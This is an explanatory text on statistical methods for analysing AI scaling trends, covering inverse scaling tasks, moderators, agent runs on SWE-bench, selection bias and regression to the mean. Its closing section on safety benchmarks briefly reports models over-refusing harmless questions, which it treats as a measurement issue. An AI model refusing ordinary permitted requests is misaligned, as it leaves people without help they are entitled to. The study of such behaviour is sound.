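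Unwanted imitation means copying errors that people make. In the Modus Tollens task, an AI model might be told that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog. It follows that he has no pet, but people often get this form of argument wrong. Their mistakes are in the training text, so a model that predicts text better may also predict the mistakes better. Modus Tollens is the only prize task in this group, though McKenzie and colleagues also explain the falling scores on TruthfulQA as unwanted imitation.

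A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the intended one. In Sig Figs, an AI model must round a number such as 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, choosing between 94000 and 93786.33. Small models guess, while some larger ones consistently round to two decimal places instead. The other tasks in the distractor group are NeQA, Pattern Match Suppression and Into the Unknown.

The last proposed cause is a set of examples that are correct but misleading. The prompt for Hindsight Neglect contains ten example bets, in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. The final question describes someone who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, took the bet and won. An AI model that has learned the pattern will approve of the bet because it won. Repetitive Algebra also fits this category because the last example has a different answer from all the others,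 and larger AI models in some families copy that answer.

These explanations are plausible, but McKenzie and colleagues arrived at them by studying tasks they already knew showed inverse scaling. Testing them would require comparable tasks without the proposed causes, which the eleven tasks don't include. The eleven tasks are also a poor basis for comparing the causes. McKenzie and colleagues agree with Wei and colleagues that performance may eventually recover on tasks with distractors, but they find recovery harder to predict on tasks with strong priors. On PaLM, performance recovered at least partly on two of the four tasks in each group.

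A cause may also slow improvement without reversing it. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests of Codex, an AI model trained on Python code, in which some prompts contained subtle bugs and others were clean. Larger versions wrote more correct code after both kinds of prompt, but the gap between the two widened. Counting the tasks that get worse would miss this effect, while a meta-regression could detect it as a negative β₁. Cochrane notes that in medicine, moderators usually change only the size of an effect and rarely reverse its direction.

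### Coding moderators blind

The way researchers test AI models may also help explain why some tasks improve with scale and others worsen. The range of model sizes matters because a trend can change direction. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy stayed near chance up to about 10²² operations of training compute and then fell in several model families, so a study limited to models below that level would have found a flat trend.

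Examples in the prompt also affect scaling trends, though not always in the same direction. McKenzie and colleagues repeated the prize tasks with up to 72 examples. Trends improved for Prompt Injection, Modus Tollens, Repetitive Algebra and Pattern Match Suppression. Memo Trap still showed inverse scaling on Anthropic's models, and for Sig Figs the examples made performance worse in every model family tested. Step-by-step reasoning is another strong candidate, since it removed most of the reversals that Saxena and colleagues found in image-reading AI models.

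The table suggests how to record each moderator.

| Moderator | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Strong prior | Whether the right answer contradicts a familiar phrase, fact or definition |
| Unwanted imitation | Whether published evidence shows that people often make the same error |
| Distractor task | Whether an easier reading of the question leads to a different answer |
| Misleading examples | Whether the examples share a feature that gives the wrong answer on the test question |
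| Scale range | Training compute of the smallest and largest AI models, as logarithms |
| Examples in the prompt | Their number |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Absent, requested in the prompt, or built into the AI model |
| Answer format | Free text or number of choices, and how often the commonest answer is correct |
| AI model family | Developer and series, and whether the AI model had further training to follow instructions |

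Each proposed cause needs its own yes-or-no entry because one task can fit several. Wei and colleagues treat Memo Trap as a distractor task, while McKenzie and colleagues class it as a strong-prior task, and both descriptions are reasonable. A coder who had to choose one could easily pick whichever made the results look tidier.

To prevent this, two people should code every task separately from written rules, seeing only the prompts and correct answers, not the scores. The analyst then reports how often they agreed, settles the disagreements, and saves the final coding before calculating any slopes. Removing the tasks' names and mixing the suspicious tasks with ordinary ones also helps. Even so, anyone who knows this literature will recognise Memo Trap and remember its results. Cochrane acknowledges the same difficulty in medicine, where reviewers often know the main trials before they write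 their plan. The most convincing test therefore uses tasks that nobody has run yet.

Unlike the four causes, the moderators in the lower half of the table can be studied within a single task. A researcher can run the task with and without examples, or on several families, and compare the slopes. Cochrane considers differences within studies more reliable than differences between them. The same reasoning applies to tasks, because two versions of one task have the same subject and mostly the same questions, while different tasks may share neither.

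### The same behaviour in 126 software agents

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest moderator analyses in AI evaluation. It examines how an agent's behaviour relates to its success, rather than the effect of scale, but the statistical problems are the same. The data cover 64,380 runs in which AI agents tried to fix real faults in Python software from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The runs came from 126 configurations, each pairing an AI model with one of 43 frameworks, the software that gives the model its tools and workflow.

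Each configuration plays the part of a study. For each of 13 measures of behaviour, such as the number of turns an agent took or the share of turns that produced an error, Ma and colleagues compared successful and failed runs within the configuration. Their effect size is the rank-biserial correlation,

r = 1 − 2U / (n₁n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of successful and failed runs and U is the Mann–Whitney statistic, which compares every successful run with every failed one. They set the sign so that a positive r means lower values go with success. If there are no ties, an r of 0.32 for the number of turns means that the successful run is the shorter one in 66% of those pairs. They left out configurations with fewer than 20 runs, five successes or five failures, which left 119.

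| Behaviour | Average r | Configurations with positive / negative r | I² | Variance explained by framework | Variance explained by AI model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.320 | 111 / 4 | 91.4% | 64.3% | 10.0% |
| Returning to earlier action patterns | 0.263 | 113 / 3 | 90.3% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| Share of actions spent exploring code | 0.018 | 61 / 44 | 89.4% | 34.7% | 16.1% |
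| Share of actions spent on tests | −0.036 | 29 / 55 | 75.7% | 34.2% | 32.1% |
| Error rate | 0.006 | 47 / 48 | 69.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |

Successful runs were shorter in almost all configurations, although the strength of the relationship varied. They had lower error rates in 47 configurations and higher ones in 48, while 24 showed neither pattern. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors may mean the agent is persistently repairing its work in a framework built around quick cycles of editing and testing, but that it is lost in one that encourages long exploration.

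They call the balanced split direct evidence that error rate plays opposite roles, but this is vote counting by direction. Chance would also produce a split close to 47 and 48 if error rate had no relationship with success in any configuration. The I² of 69.4% is better evidence, since it corresponds to a Q of about 386 on 118 degrees of freedom, far more variation than chance would produce. Because the average is almost zero, some of the true correlations must be positive and others negative.

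They are probably small, however. A typical configuration has about 500 runs, nearly half of them successful, which gives r a standard error of about 0.05. An I² of 69.4% then implies a τ of roughly 0.08. With an r of 0.08, the successful run has the lower error rate in 54% of pairs, so in most configurations error rate is only weakly related to success in either direction. The same rough calculation gives a τ of 0.17 for the number of turns. Ma and colleagues do not report τ. They describe their analysis as random-effects, which is a little misleading because their formula for the average uses common-effect weights.

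### When random labels explain a third of the variance

Ma and colleagues fitted one meta-regression with framework as the moderator and another with AI model family, because 119 results were too few to estimate both sets of differences together. For the number of turns, framework explained 64% of the variance in r, and model family explained 10%.

A moderator with 43 categories will explain a lot of variance even if the labels are meaningless. Many frameworks appear in only one or two configurations, and a category with a single member fits its result perfectly. To measure this effect, Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels among the configurations 2,000 times and refitted the meta-regression after each shuffle. Across the 13 behaviours, the shuffled labels explained 33% of the variance on average, and more than about 45% in one shuffle out of 20.

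The 64% for the number of turns is well above that level. Its bootstrap interval runs from 52% to 81%, and the figure stays between 53% and 80% when any one framework is left out. Six other behaviours passed the check, with figures between 44% and 51%. The 35.5% for error rate did not pass, so the study shows that configurations disagree about errors but not why. Ma and colleagues also tested seven yes-or-no rules from earlier research, such as running a test after editing the code, and framework passed the check for only one of them. Framework passed for 8 of the 20 behaviours and rules in total, when chance alone would produce about one.

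The raw percentages also favour framework over family because there were only six families. In an ordinary regression on 119 results, 43 random groups would explain about 36% of the variance, and six would explain about 4%. For the number of turns, framework is still clearly ahead after allowing for this. Without such a baseline, readers can't tell whether a moderator explains a lot of variance because it is strong or because it has many categories.

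### Moderators that occur together

Framework and family are also hard to separate because 36 of the frameworks appear with only one family. If a framework's runs differ from the rest, the cause may be the AI model its developers chose. Ma and colleagues partly avoid this problem by following three AI models that each appeared in six to eight frameworks, and by comparing 33 AI models in a single framework. Agents behaved very differently when the framework changed but the AI model stayed the same. In the group of agents with long exploratory runs, the AI model usually mattered more. However, these comparisons only cover how agents behaved, not how their behaviour related to success.

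When two moderators nearly always occur together, they are confounded, and meta-regression cannot show which one matters. Cochrane gives the example of bone marrow transplants between siblings. Results might vary with the donor's age, but siblings are usually close in age, and the patient's age probably explains the variation.

Confounding is severe among the prize tasks. Both tasks with misleading examples necessarily have examples in the prompt, and the only task in the imitation group, Modus Tollens, is also one where the right answer is always "Yes". In the eight-task example, suppose F, G and H were multiple-choice tasks and the other five required free-text answers. Answer format would then be coded identically to the misleading cue, with the same difference of −0.83 and the same p-value of 1/56. No statistical method could separate their effects using these eight tasks. The analyst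 would need some multiple-choice tasks without a cue and some free-text tasks with one.

A table of how often each pair of moderators occurs together takes a few minutes to make and shows whether a meta-regression is worth running. If two moderators occur in almost exactly the same tasks, it is more honest to report them as a single moderator, such as "multiple-choice tasks with a misleading cue".

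### Too few tasks

Cochrane advises having at least ten studies for each moderator in a meta-regression. By that standard, the eight-task example is too small for even one moderator. Including the four proposed causes as yes-or-no moderators would require 40 tasks, and more if some causes were rare. With only one imitation task, the estimated effect of imitation is the difference between that task and the others.

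Ten studies per moderator is a minimum for a stable calculation, but it doesn't guarantee a useful answer. In simulations by Viechtbauer and colleagues, a moderator that explained a third of the true variance required about 40 studies for 80% power, and one that explained a ninth required up to 80 studies.

Similarly, for scaling, suppose the slopes have standard errors of 0.15 and a τ of 0.40 remains after fitting the moderator. Detecting a difference of 0.30 between two equal groups with 80% power then takes about 65 tasks. The 0.83 difference in the example would take only about ten. Most collections of tasks are therefore large enough to detect only very strong moderators, and a non-significant result for a weaker one is weak evidence that it has no effect.

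Borderline results also depend on the method. Viechtbauer and colleagues reanalysed 46 studies of whether writing exercises help schoolchildren learn, testing programme length as a moderator. The standard test gave p-values from 0.036 to 0.063, depending on the estimator of τ². With one of the estimators that made this test significant, neither the Hartung–Knapp method nor a permutation test found a significant relationship.

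### Task-level patterns and question-level causes

A pattern across tasks doesn't have to hold for the questions inside them. Suppose three invented tasks differ in their share of questions that contain a negation. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changes with each tenfold increase in parameters.

| Share of questions with a negation | Questions without a negation | Questions with a negation | Whole task |
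|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 12 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Tasks with more negation have lower slopes, so a meta-regression across tasks would find a strong negative relationship. Yet within every task, accuracy rises faster, or falls less, on the questions that contain a negation. Something else about the third task must lower its slope. Perhaps it consists of logic puzzles, which happen to use many negations. Removing the negations would make the trend worse.

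Inferring a relationship among individual questions from a relationship among tasks is called the ecological fallacy. Comparing tasks can also hide a real cause. If every task had the same share of negated questions, the tasks' slopes would show no relationship with negation, however much it mattered to individual questions. Viechtbauer and López-López illustrate both errors with imaginary medical trials in *Location-scale models for meta-analysis*. In one set, trials with older patients find larger benefits although age makes no difference within any trial. In another set, age makes a difference within each trial, but trials with older patients don't find larger benefits.

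With every AI model's answer to every question, an analyst can estimate the two relationships separately. Let zᵢ be 1 if question i contains a negation, let z̄ₜ be the share of such questions in task t, and let xₘ be the size of AI model m on a logarithmic scale. The regression on individual answers then gains the terms

δ₁(zᵢ − z̄ₜ)xₘ + δ₂z̄ₜxₘ

along with matching terms without xₘ. The first coefficient, δ₁, compares the slopes of questions within the same task, and δ₂ compares the tasks. If only task-level slopes are available, the analyst can estimate only the second, and should describe it as a difference between tasks. Even δ₁ is not proof of a cause, since negated questions may also be longer or harder than their neighbours.

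### Moderators that change the spread

An ordinary meta-regression lets the average slope depend on the moderator but assumes that the remaining τ is the same for all tasks. A location-scale model drops this assumption. (Here "scale" is a statistical term for spread and has nothing to do with the size of an AI model.) It adds a second equation,

ln τᵢ² = α₀ + α₁wᵢ

where wᵢ is a moderator, possibly the same one as in the first equation. The logarithm guarantees a positive variance. If wᵢ is 0 or 1, e^α₁ is the ratio between the two groups' values of τ².

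Viechtbauer and López-López applied this to 48 studies of writing exercises in schools. The exercises had nearly the same average effect in mathematics (0.25 standard deviations) as in science (0.22), but the between-study variance, τ², was 0.030 in mathematics and 0.306 in science. The prediction interval ran from −0.12 to 0.61 for a new mathematics study and from −0.97 to 1.42 for a new science study. A teacher could therefore expect a modest benefit in mathematics, but in science the exercises might help a lot or do considerable harm.

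A difference of this kind would matter just as much for scaling. Suppose that tasks have the same average slope, 0.20, with and without step-by-step reasoning, but that τ is 0.10 with reasoning and 0.40 without it. If the slopes are normally distributed, performance falls with scale on about 2% of tasks with reasoning and 31% without it.

The method has to estimate spreads, which is much harder than estimating averages. Only nine of the 48 studies were about science, and the evidence for different spreads was modest (p = 0.045 for the comparison of three school subjects) and weakened after adjustment for study size (p = 0.10). Viechtbauer and López-López advise against using it in small meta-analyses. For the eight invented tasks, separate estimates of τ² are 0.009 without the cue and zero with it, but the zero is close to worthless because it comes from only three tasks.

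### When a direct experiment is better

A researcher who can change the moderator should usually do so rather than rely on differences between existing tasks. To study misleading cues, the researcher would write two versions of every question, such as a request to finish a famous phrase with a different word and the same request for an unfamiliar phrase. The researcher then tests both versions on the same AI models, fits a slope to each version, and pools the differences between the paired slopes in a random-effects model. This keeps the subject, answer format and AI models the same within each comparison.

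Testing each task both with and without the cue can make the estimate of the cue's effect much more precise. Suppose again that τ is 0.40 and each slope has a standard error of 0.15. Comparing four tasks that have a cue with four that lack one gives a standard error of about 0.30 for the difference. Testing all eight tasks in both versions gives about 0.10, if the effect of the cue varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20. Errors that the AI models share across the two versions would cancel, reducing the standard error further.

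Anything in the prompt is easy to vary in experiments, including the number of examples, the answer format, a request for reasoning and a limit on answer length. These experiments still need enough tasks. Ma and colleagues tested a small intervention on 14 software faults, requiring an agent to locate the fault again after an error. The number of faults it fixed rose from two to three, which is compatible with almost any effect.

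Changing one property of a task without changing another is also hard. An unfamiliar phrase may be more difficult to complete for reasons unrelated to memorisation, so the researcher should check that small AI models perform about equally well on the familiar and unfamiliar versions. If the moderator is an AI model's training data or family, an experiment requires training new models, so meta-regression on existing results is often the only option. Findings from meta-regression are best treated as suggestions for what to test next.

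## How the choice of tasks biases the result

A pooled mean depends on how researchers found the tasks that went into it. Suppose 20 ordinary tasks have an average slope of 0.30, and 11 tasks that won a contest for finding tasks on which larger models do worse have an average slope of −0.30. The average over all 31 is 0.09. If the contest had awarded five more prizes to tasks with the same average slope as the other winners, the overall average would be 0.03, even though the AI models were the same.

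### Contests, test suites and surprising papers

Entrants to the Inverse Scaling Prize searched for declining tasks before submitting, so its eleven winners among 99 entries do not give a rate of inverse scaling. Entrants also chose the examples, which makes the size of the declines suspect. The organisers recognised this risk, and McKenzie and colleagues print the judges' criteria, which include whether the decline reappears when someone rebuilds the task from its description.

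To win, a task had to show some decline on the contest's private AI models, so those models were not a fully independent check. PaLM's results played no part in the selection. The recovery on several tasks may be due to PaLM's greater size, but declines also tend to look weaker on AI models that were not used to choose the tasks.

General test suites are better for estimating an average, though their designers also choose which tasks to include. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the 57-subject test MMLU concentrates on tasks that its designers expected to improve with scale. BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks from many researchers, and its organisers neither asked for inverse scaling nor excluded it. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports inverse scaling on 12 of 204 BIG-Bench tasks, or about 6%. This figure has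 the usual weaknesses of a count, but its denominator is meaningful because the tasks were not collected to show inverse scaling.

A collection of published papers has no such denominator, because researchers and journals prefer striking results. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) estimated the effect of this preference in more than 68,000 meta-analyses. The table gives the median probability that a real effect exists, before and after adjusting for selective publication, and the estimated bias in standard deviations.

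| Field | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.0% | 29.7% | 0.13 |
| Psychology | 98.9% | 55.7% | 0.13 |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% | 70.7% | 0.33 |
| Economics | 99.9% | 29.7% | 0.15 |

These figures are not direct evidence about AI research, where the preference may favour both improvements and declines. Developers like to publicise improvements, while a paper about larger AI models doing worse is interesting because the result is unexpected. If flat trends go unpublished, the pooled mean may be about right, but the estimated spread will be far too large. Suppose true slopes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation (τ) of 0.10, every standard error is 0.20, and researchers publish only significant slopes. About 8% of slopes would be published, and a meta-analysis of them would estimate τ at about 0.45.

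| Source of tasks | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Contest for worsening tasks | Whether such tasks exist, and whether several AI model families share the decline | The average slope, or the share of tasks that get worse |
| General test suite | The average slope, the spread and the share of declines in that suite | The same figures for kinds of task the designers left out |
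| Papers with surprising results | Which effects deserve a fresh test | How large or how common the effects are |

### Problems chosen because small AI models did better

Researchers can also introduce this bias within a general test suite by selecting the problems that show a particular result and then measuring that result on the same data. Hakim tested 31 AI models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. For each problem, Hakim subtracted the average accuracy of the large models (at least 70 billion parameters) from that of the small ones (up to 10 billion).

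Small AI models did better on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28.4 percentage points. On those problems, Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups divided by their typical standard deviation, was 1.34, which Hakim describes as a very large effect.

The average gap across the 115 problems had to be positive, because a problem needed a positive gap to be included. The rule in the main text is any gap above zero, and the rule in an appendix is a gap of more than 5 points. Either rule explains why all 115 gaps are positive, which Hakim takes as a sign of "systematic rather than sporadic degradation". The significance tests have the same flaw, because they compare small and large AI models on problems chosen for the gap between those models.

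Regression to the mean also inflates the size of the gap. When people select cases for an extreme measurement, they tend to pick ones that chance pushed in that direction, so a new measurement is usually less extreme. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains this with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads every time. Those ten flips cannot distinguish them from the rigged coins, but another ten would.

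Engstrom and colleagues found this problem in a new version of the test set for ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition. Another team had built the new version, choosing images so that people agreed with the labels about as often as they did for the original. AI models scored 11.7 points lower on it. But the team had estimated agreement from only about ten people per image, so some images were included because their ratings were too high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new ratings per image, agreement was 4.5 points lower for the new images than for the old ones, although the first ratings had put it 2 points higher. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of the drop, plus or minus 1.5, remained unexplained.

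### How luck can produce a large gap

A made-up example shows how much luck could matter in a study like Hakim's. Suppose five large AI models each have a 70% chance of solving every problem, independently. On 16% of problems, at most two of them will be right, purely by luck. Suppose five small AI models each have a 60% chance. On about 25% of problems, more small models than large ones will be right, even though the large ones are better on every problem. The table shows what happens if an analyst selects those problems and then tests new AI models with the same abilities on them.

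| | All problems | Selected problems | Selected problems, new AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small AI models | 60% | 79% | 60% |
| Large AI models | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Lead of the small ones | −10 points | 29 points | −10 points |

Cohen's d on the selected problems is about 1.8, so a gap of 28.4 points and a d of 1.34 are possible even if no problem truly favours small AI models.

Chance plays a smaller role in real data than in this example. Hakim found that 27% of problems were easy or hard for almost every AI model, which helps explain why the rule selected 7.7% of problems and not 25%. Models also share many errors, so several large ones may fail on the same problem for a reason other than chance. However, Hakim's average for large models may be based on very few of them. Hakim reports eleven in an appendix but lists only four models with at least 70 billion parameters. The size of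 the gap is also uncertain, since Hakim gives it as 24.6 and 39.9 points elsewhere.

### A better estimate of how many questions get worse

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, asked a similar question and measured how much the results varied by chance. They trained five sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, from scratch ten times each. They then trained every copy further on each task, in five separate runs. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, two copies of the same size that differed only in the random seed for this last stage gave different answers to about 8% of questions, though their overall accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. Differences between single copies on individual questions are therefore mostly noise.

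To estimate that noise, Zhong and colleagues formed two mixed groups, each with five copies of the smallest size and five of the largest. The groups have the same make-up, so if one beats the other on a question, the lead is due to luck. They compared how often leads of various sizes occurred between the mixed groups with how often the small copies had such leads over the large ones. The small copies led by at least 40 points on 4.22% of questions, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. The difference, 3.87%, is a lower bound on the share of questions that truly get worse, because when the large copies are at least as good, the small copies gain such leads by luck no more often than a mixed group does.

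In a simple comparison of one copy of each of the two largest sizes, the larger model did worse on 4.5% of questions, but the lower bound on true declines was only 1.2%. Some declines are therefore real, but a raw count can overstate the evidence for them. When Zhong and colleagues read the declining questions, they found that some labels were correct but more than usual were wrong or disputed. Selecting questions that large AI models get wrong therefore also selects for mistakes in the answer key.

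Few researchers can train a very large AI model ten times. Hakim's data would allow a rougher version, in which the models are split into two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. This treats models of similar size as interchangeable, which is doubtful because eleven of the 31 are versions of Meta's Llama.

### The experiment with short answers

Hakim's explanation for the 115 problems is that large AI models write too much and that this leads to errors. To test it, Hakim gave the problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt: the ordinary prompt, one that asked for a short response (such as a solution in under 50 words), and one that asked for the answer alone.

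| Prompt | Small AI models | Large AI models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Short response | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

This is much better evidence than the selected gaps, because the problems and the AI models stayed the same while the prompt changed. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to ask for brevity in the prompt. Doing so cut the large AI models' median response from 197 tokens to 78, so the instruction worked as intended.

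However, the experiment covered only the selected problems, so regression to the mean is still possible. Hakim had the AI models always choose the most probable next token, so repeating the ordinary prompt should reproduce the same lucky and unlucky answers. But a new prompt can change any answer that was a close call. On problems chosen because large AI models had failed them, most of those changes will be improvements, even if the new wording has nothing to do with length.

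The expected gap after a neutral change of prompt is approximately

new gap = m + r(g − m)

where g is the gap on the selected problems, m is the average gap on all problems, and r is the correlation between the problems' gaps in two independent measurements. On problems with ordinary scaling, Hakim reports 68.2% for small AI models and 78.7% for large ones, so −10 points is a reasonable guess for m. The actual gap fell by 29.4 points, from 44.2 to 14.8.

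| Correlation r | Expected gap after a neutral change | Fall due to regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 39 points | 5 points |
| 0.8 | 33 points | 11 points |
| 0.6 | 23 points | 22 points |
| 0.46 | 15 points | 29 points |

Nobody has measured r for these problems, but it can be roughly estimated from the small AI models' results. Selection favoured problems on which these models had been lucky, so their accuracy should have fallen from 84.4% towards 68.2% even if the short prompt had no effect. It fell by only 3.1 points, about a fifth of the way, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.8. If r is the same for the large AI models, regression to the mean explains about a third of the fall in the gap, and the short prompt explains the rest. This is a rough guess, because brevity may have helped the small AI models and hidden some of their decline, and because an average over few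 large AI models would contain more luck.

On BoolQ, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the short version also asked for a reason, so the change was closer to a neutral rewording. The gap rose slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points, which hints that regression to the mean was not strong, since strong regression would have reduced the gap. However, BoolQ supplied at most 34 problems, and Hakim explains the result differently, arguing that reading comprehension benefits from longer answers.

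Hakim's strongest claim rests on two benchmarks where small AI models led with the ordinary prompt and large ones led with a short prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models led by 13.1 points with the ordinary prompt, and the large ones led by 7.7 with the short one. On science questions from MMLU, the small models led by 27.3 points and then the large ones by 15.9. Hakim considers this proof that large models have abilities that don't show with ordinary prompts. But if large models are better on average, regression to the mean can also reverse the gap on problems selected because small models led, as it did in the invented example. The two benchmarks supplied only 13 and 11 problems.

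Some of the improvement may also come from scoring. The scoring software marked a response wrong if it could not find an answer. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt did not say how to answer, while the short one asked for a letter and one sentence. Hakim checked 200 random responses and found the software read 98.5% of them correctly. The error rate is probably higher on problems selected because large AI models seemed to fail them.

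Hakim also acknowledges that the large AI models in the experiment were chosen partly because they showed the problem strongly, which is why the gap started at 44.2 points and not 28.4. Hakim therefore calls the 67% reduction in the gap an upper bound.

### Checks that would settle it

The simplest check, which needs no new data, is to divide the 31 AI models into two halves, each with small and large models, then select problems using one half and measure the gap on the other. Each model family should stay within one half, so that versions of Llama, for example, do not appear in both. Luck explains little of the gap if it remains near 28 points, and nearly all of it if it disappears.

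The most useful addition to the experiment would be a prompt with new wording and the same answer format but no length limit. Regression to the mean affects both this prompt and the short one, so the difference between their results would measure the effect of brevity. Running the short prompt on all 1,485 problems would also show whether it worsens results on the others, which someone choosing a prompt needs to know.

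To test the more general claim, a researcher would first describe what the 115 problems have in common, then write new problems that fit the description without seeing any AI model's answers. If small AI models did better than large ones on the new problems, selection on the outcome could not be the cause. If nobody can describe what the original problems have in common, it is hard to predict where the effect will appear.

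### Why funnel plots help little

Medical researchers often use a funnel plot to look for selective publication. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (2011), describe it as a scatter plot with each study's estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical, with the most precise studies at the top. Imprecise estimates scatter more widely, so the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with uninteresting results are missing, one of the lower corners will be empty.

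Egger's test checks for asymmetry in the funnel plot by fitting a weighted regression of the estimates on their standard errors. In the eight-task example, the imprecise slopes are lower on average than the precise ones, so the bottom of the plot is shifted towards decline. The test gives a p-value of 0.40, which is inconclusive. Sterne and colleagues advise against such tests with fewer than ten studies, or when all the standard errors are similar, and the eight tasks have only two different standard errors.

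Large differences between tasks make these tests even less useful. When τ is much larger than the standard errors, the points form a column instead of a funnel. For effects measured as odds ratios, Sterne and colleagues report that only one of the available tests works reasonably well when τ² exceeds 0.1, and τ² is 0.18 in the example. A plot can also be lopsided without selective publication. In the example, two of the four imprecise tasks have a misleading cue, compared with one of the four precise tasks, and this accounts for more than half of the difference between the two groups' averages. Nor does a symmetrical plot rule out selective publication, because researchers may publish striking results in both directions and leave out flat ones.

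When tasks share AI models, a badly trained large model shifts every task's slope in the same direction, which moves the whole funnel sideways without making it lopsided. The usual tests also assume independent results. Rodgers and Pustejovsky (2020), in *Evaluating meta-analytic methods to detect selective reporting*, point out that several results from one study violate this assumption. Several slopes from the same AI models violate it too. *Detecting Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses with Multiple Outcomes* simulated studies with several results each and found that no method worked well in all conditions.

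Statistical corrections can make the bias worse. A common kind assumes that non-significant results are less likely to be published, estimates how much less likely, and adjusts the mean. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) simulated a case in which the chance of publication rose gradually with statistical power and the true effects did not follow a normal distribution. Selective publication inflated the uncorrected estimate to 0.13 standard deviations. The correction wrongly attributed the shape of the distribution to selection in the opposite direction and raised the estimate to 0.17.

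### Safeguards

Preventing selection is better than correcting for it. Sterne and colleagues say that publication and reporting bias cannot exist when researchers plan a meta-analysis in advance, standardise all the analyses and include all the data. This is rarely possible in medicine, where trials take years and many teams run them. It is much easier in AI testing, because one team can run a whole test suite on a new family of models in a few days.

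The plan should first define the population of tasks that the average is meant to describe, such as every multiple-choice task in three named suites that has at least 200 questions and on which the smallest AI model scores above chance. The analyst then fixes the AI models, the measure of scale, the prompts, the scoring and the rules for excluding tasks, and publishes all of this before running anything. Even then, the person who chooses the suites may already know the results on old benchmarks. Testing AI models released after the plan is published reduces this problem but does not remove it.

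The report should list every task in the population and give the reason for each one left out. When the results come from other people's papers, some will be missing. *ROB-ME*, by Page, Sterne and colleagues, gives reviewers a structured way to assess the risk of bias from missing results, and Cochrane has added it to its handbook. Reviewers can also calculate how many unreported tasks would bring the average to zero. The eight invented slopes have a plain average of 0.10, so four unreported tasks with an average slope of −0.20 would be enough. Readers can then judge whether four such tasks are likely to exist.

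Leave-one-out results show how much the average depends on any single task. The analyst removes each task in turn and repeats the random-effects calculation.

| Task removed | Pooled slope | τ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| A | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| E | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| F | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| G | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| H | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The 95% interval for the mean includes zero whichever task is removed, so no single task changes the conclusion. Task G has the most influence on both the average and the spread. The same check is worth running with each AI model family and each source of tasks removed in turn. But it cannot detect a bias that affects all the tasks. For example, removing any one of Hakim's 115 problems would leave the gap near 28 points.

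Near-duplicate tasks need their own rule because they can reverse the sign of the average. The original eight tasks have a plain average slope of 0.10. Adding four close copies of task G, all with its slope of −0.40, lowers the average to −0.07. Random-effects weights do not prevent this, because the five versions together still get about five times the weight of a single task.

Giving each version a fifth of a task's weight restores the average of 0.10. A three-level model that groups the versions together has a similar effect, but estimates from the data how much each extra version adds. Lopez-Lopez, Van den Noortgate and colleagues compared such models with robust standard errors in *Assessing meta-regression methods for examining moderator relationships with dependent effect sizes*. Robust standard errors alone would leave the average biased towards the copied task.

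The analyst has to decide which tasks count as near-duplicates before seeing the slopes, for example by grouping tasks that share a source of questions or a template. Grouping tasks because their slopes are similar would be another form of selection on the outcome. If the right grouping is unclear, the analyst can report the average under two or three reasonable groupings so that readers can see whether its sign depends on the grouping.

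## Applying the methods to safety benchmarks

For safety tests, interpreting the slopes is often harder than selecting tasks fairly. People may disagree about whether a change is an improvement, and tests with the same label may measure different behaviour. Developers also tend to change their safety training along with model size.

### Which direction is better

An AI model that refuses more often may be safer or just less helpful, depending on which requests it refuses. In tests by Deniz and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely to 99.3% of harmful prompts but refused about 32% of harmless questions that sounded slightly dangerous. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered all the harmless questions but responded safely to only 55.5% of the harmful prompts. A meta-analysis therefore needs to treat safe responses to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones as separate outcomes.

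For some scores, neither direction is better. If a bias test gives positive scores for favouring men and negative scores for favouring women, the ideal score is zero, and a positive slope could mean more bias or less. Distance from zero is a better outcome measure. A higher score on a test of hazardous knowledge, such as questions about dangerous biology, means more potential for misuse, but it does not show that the AI model would help a malicious user.

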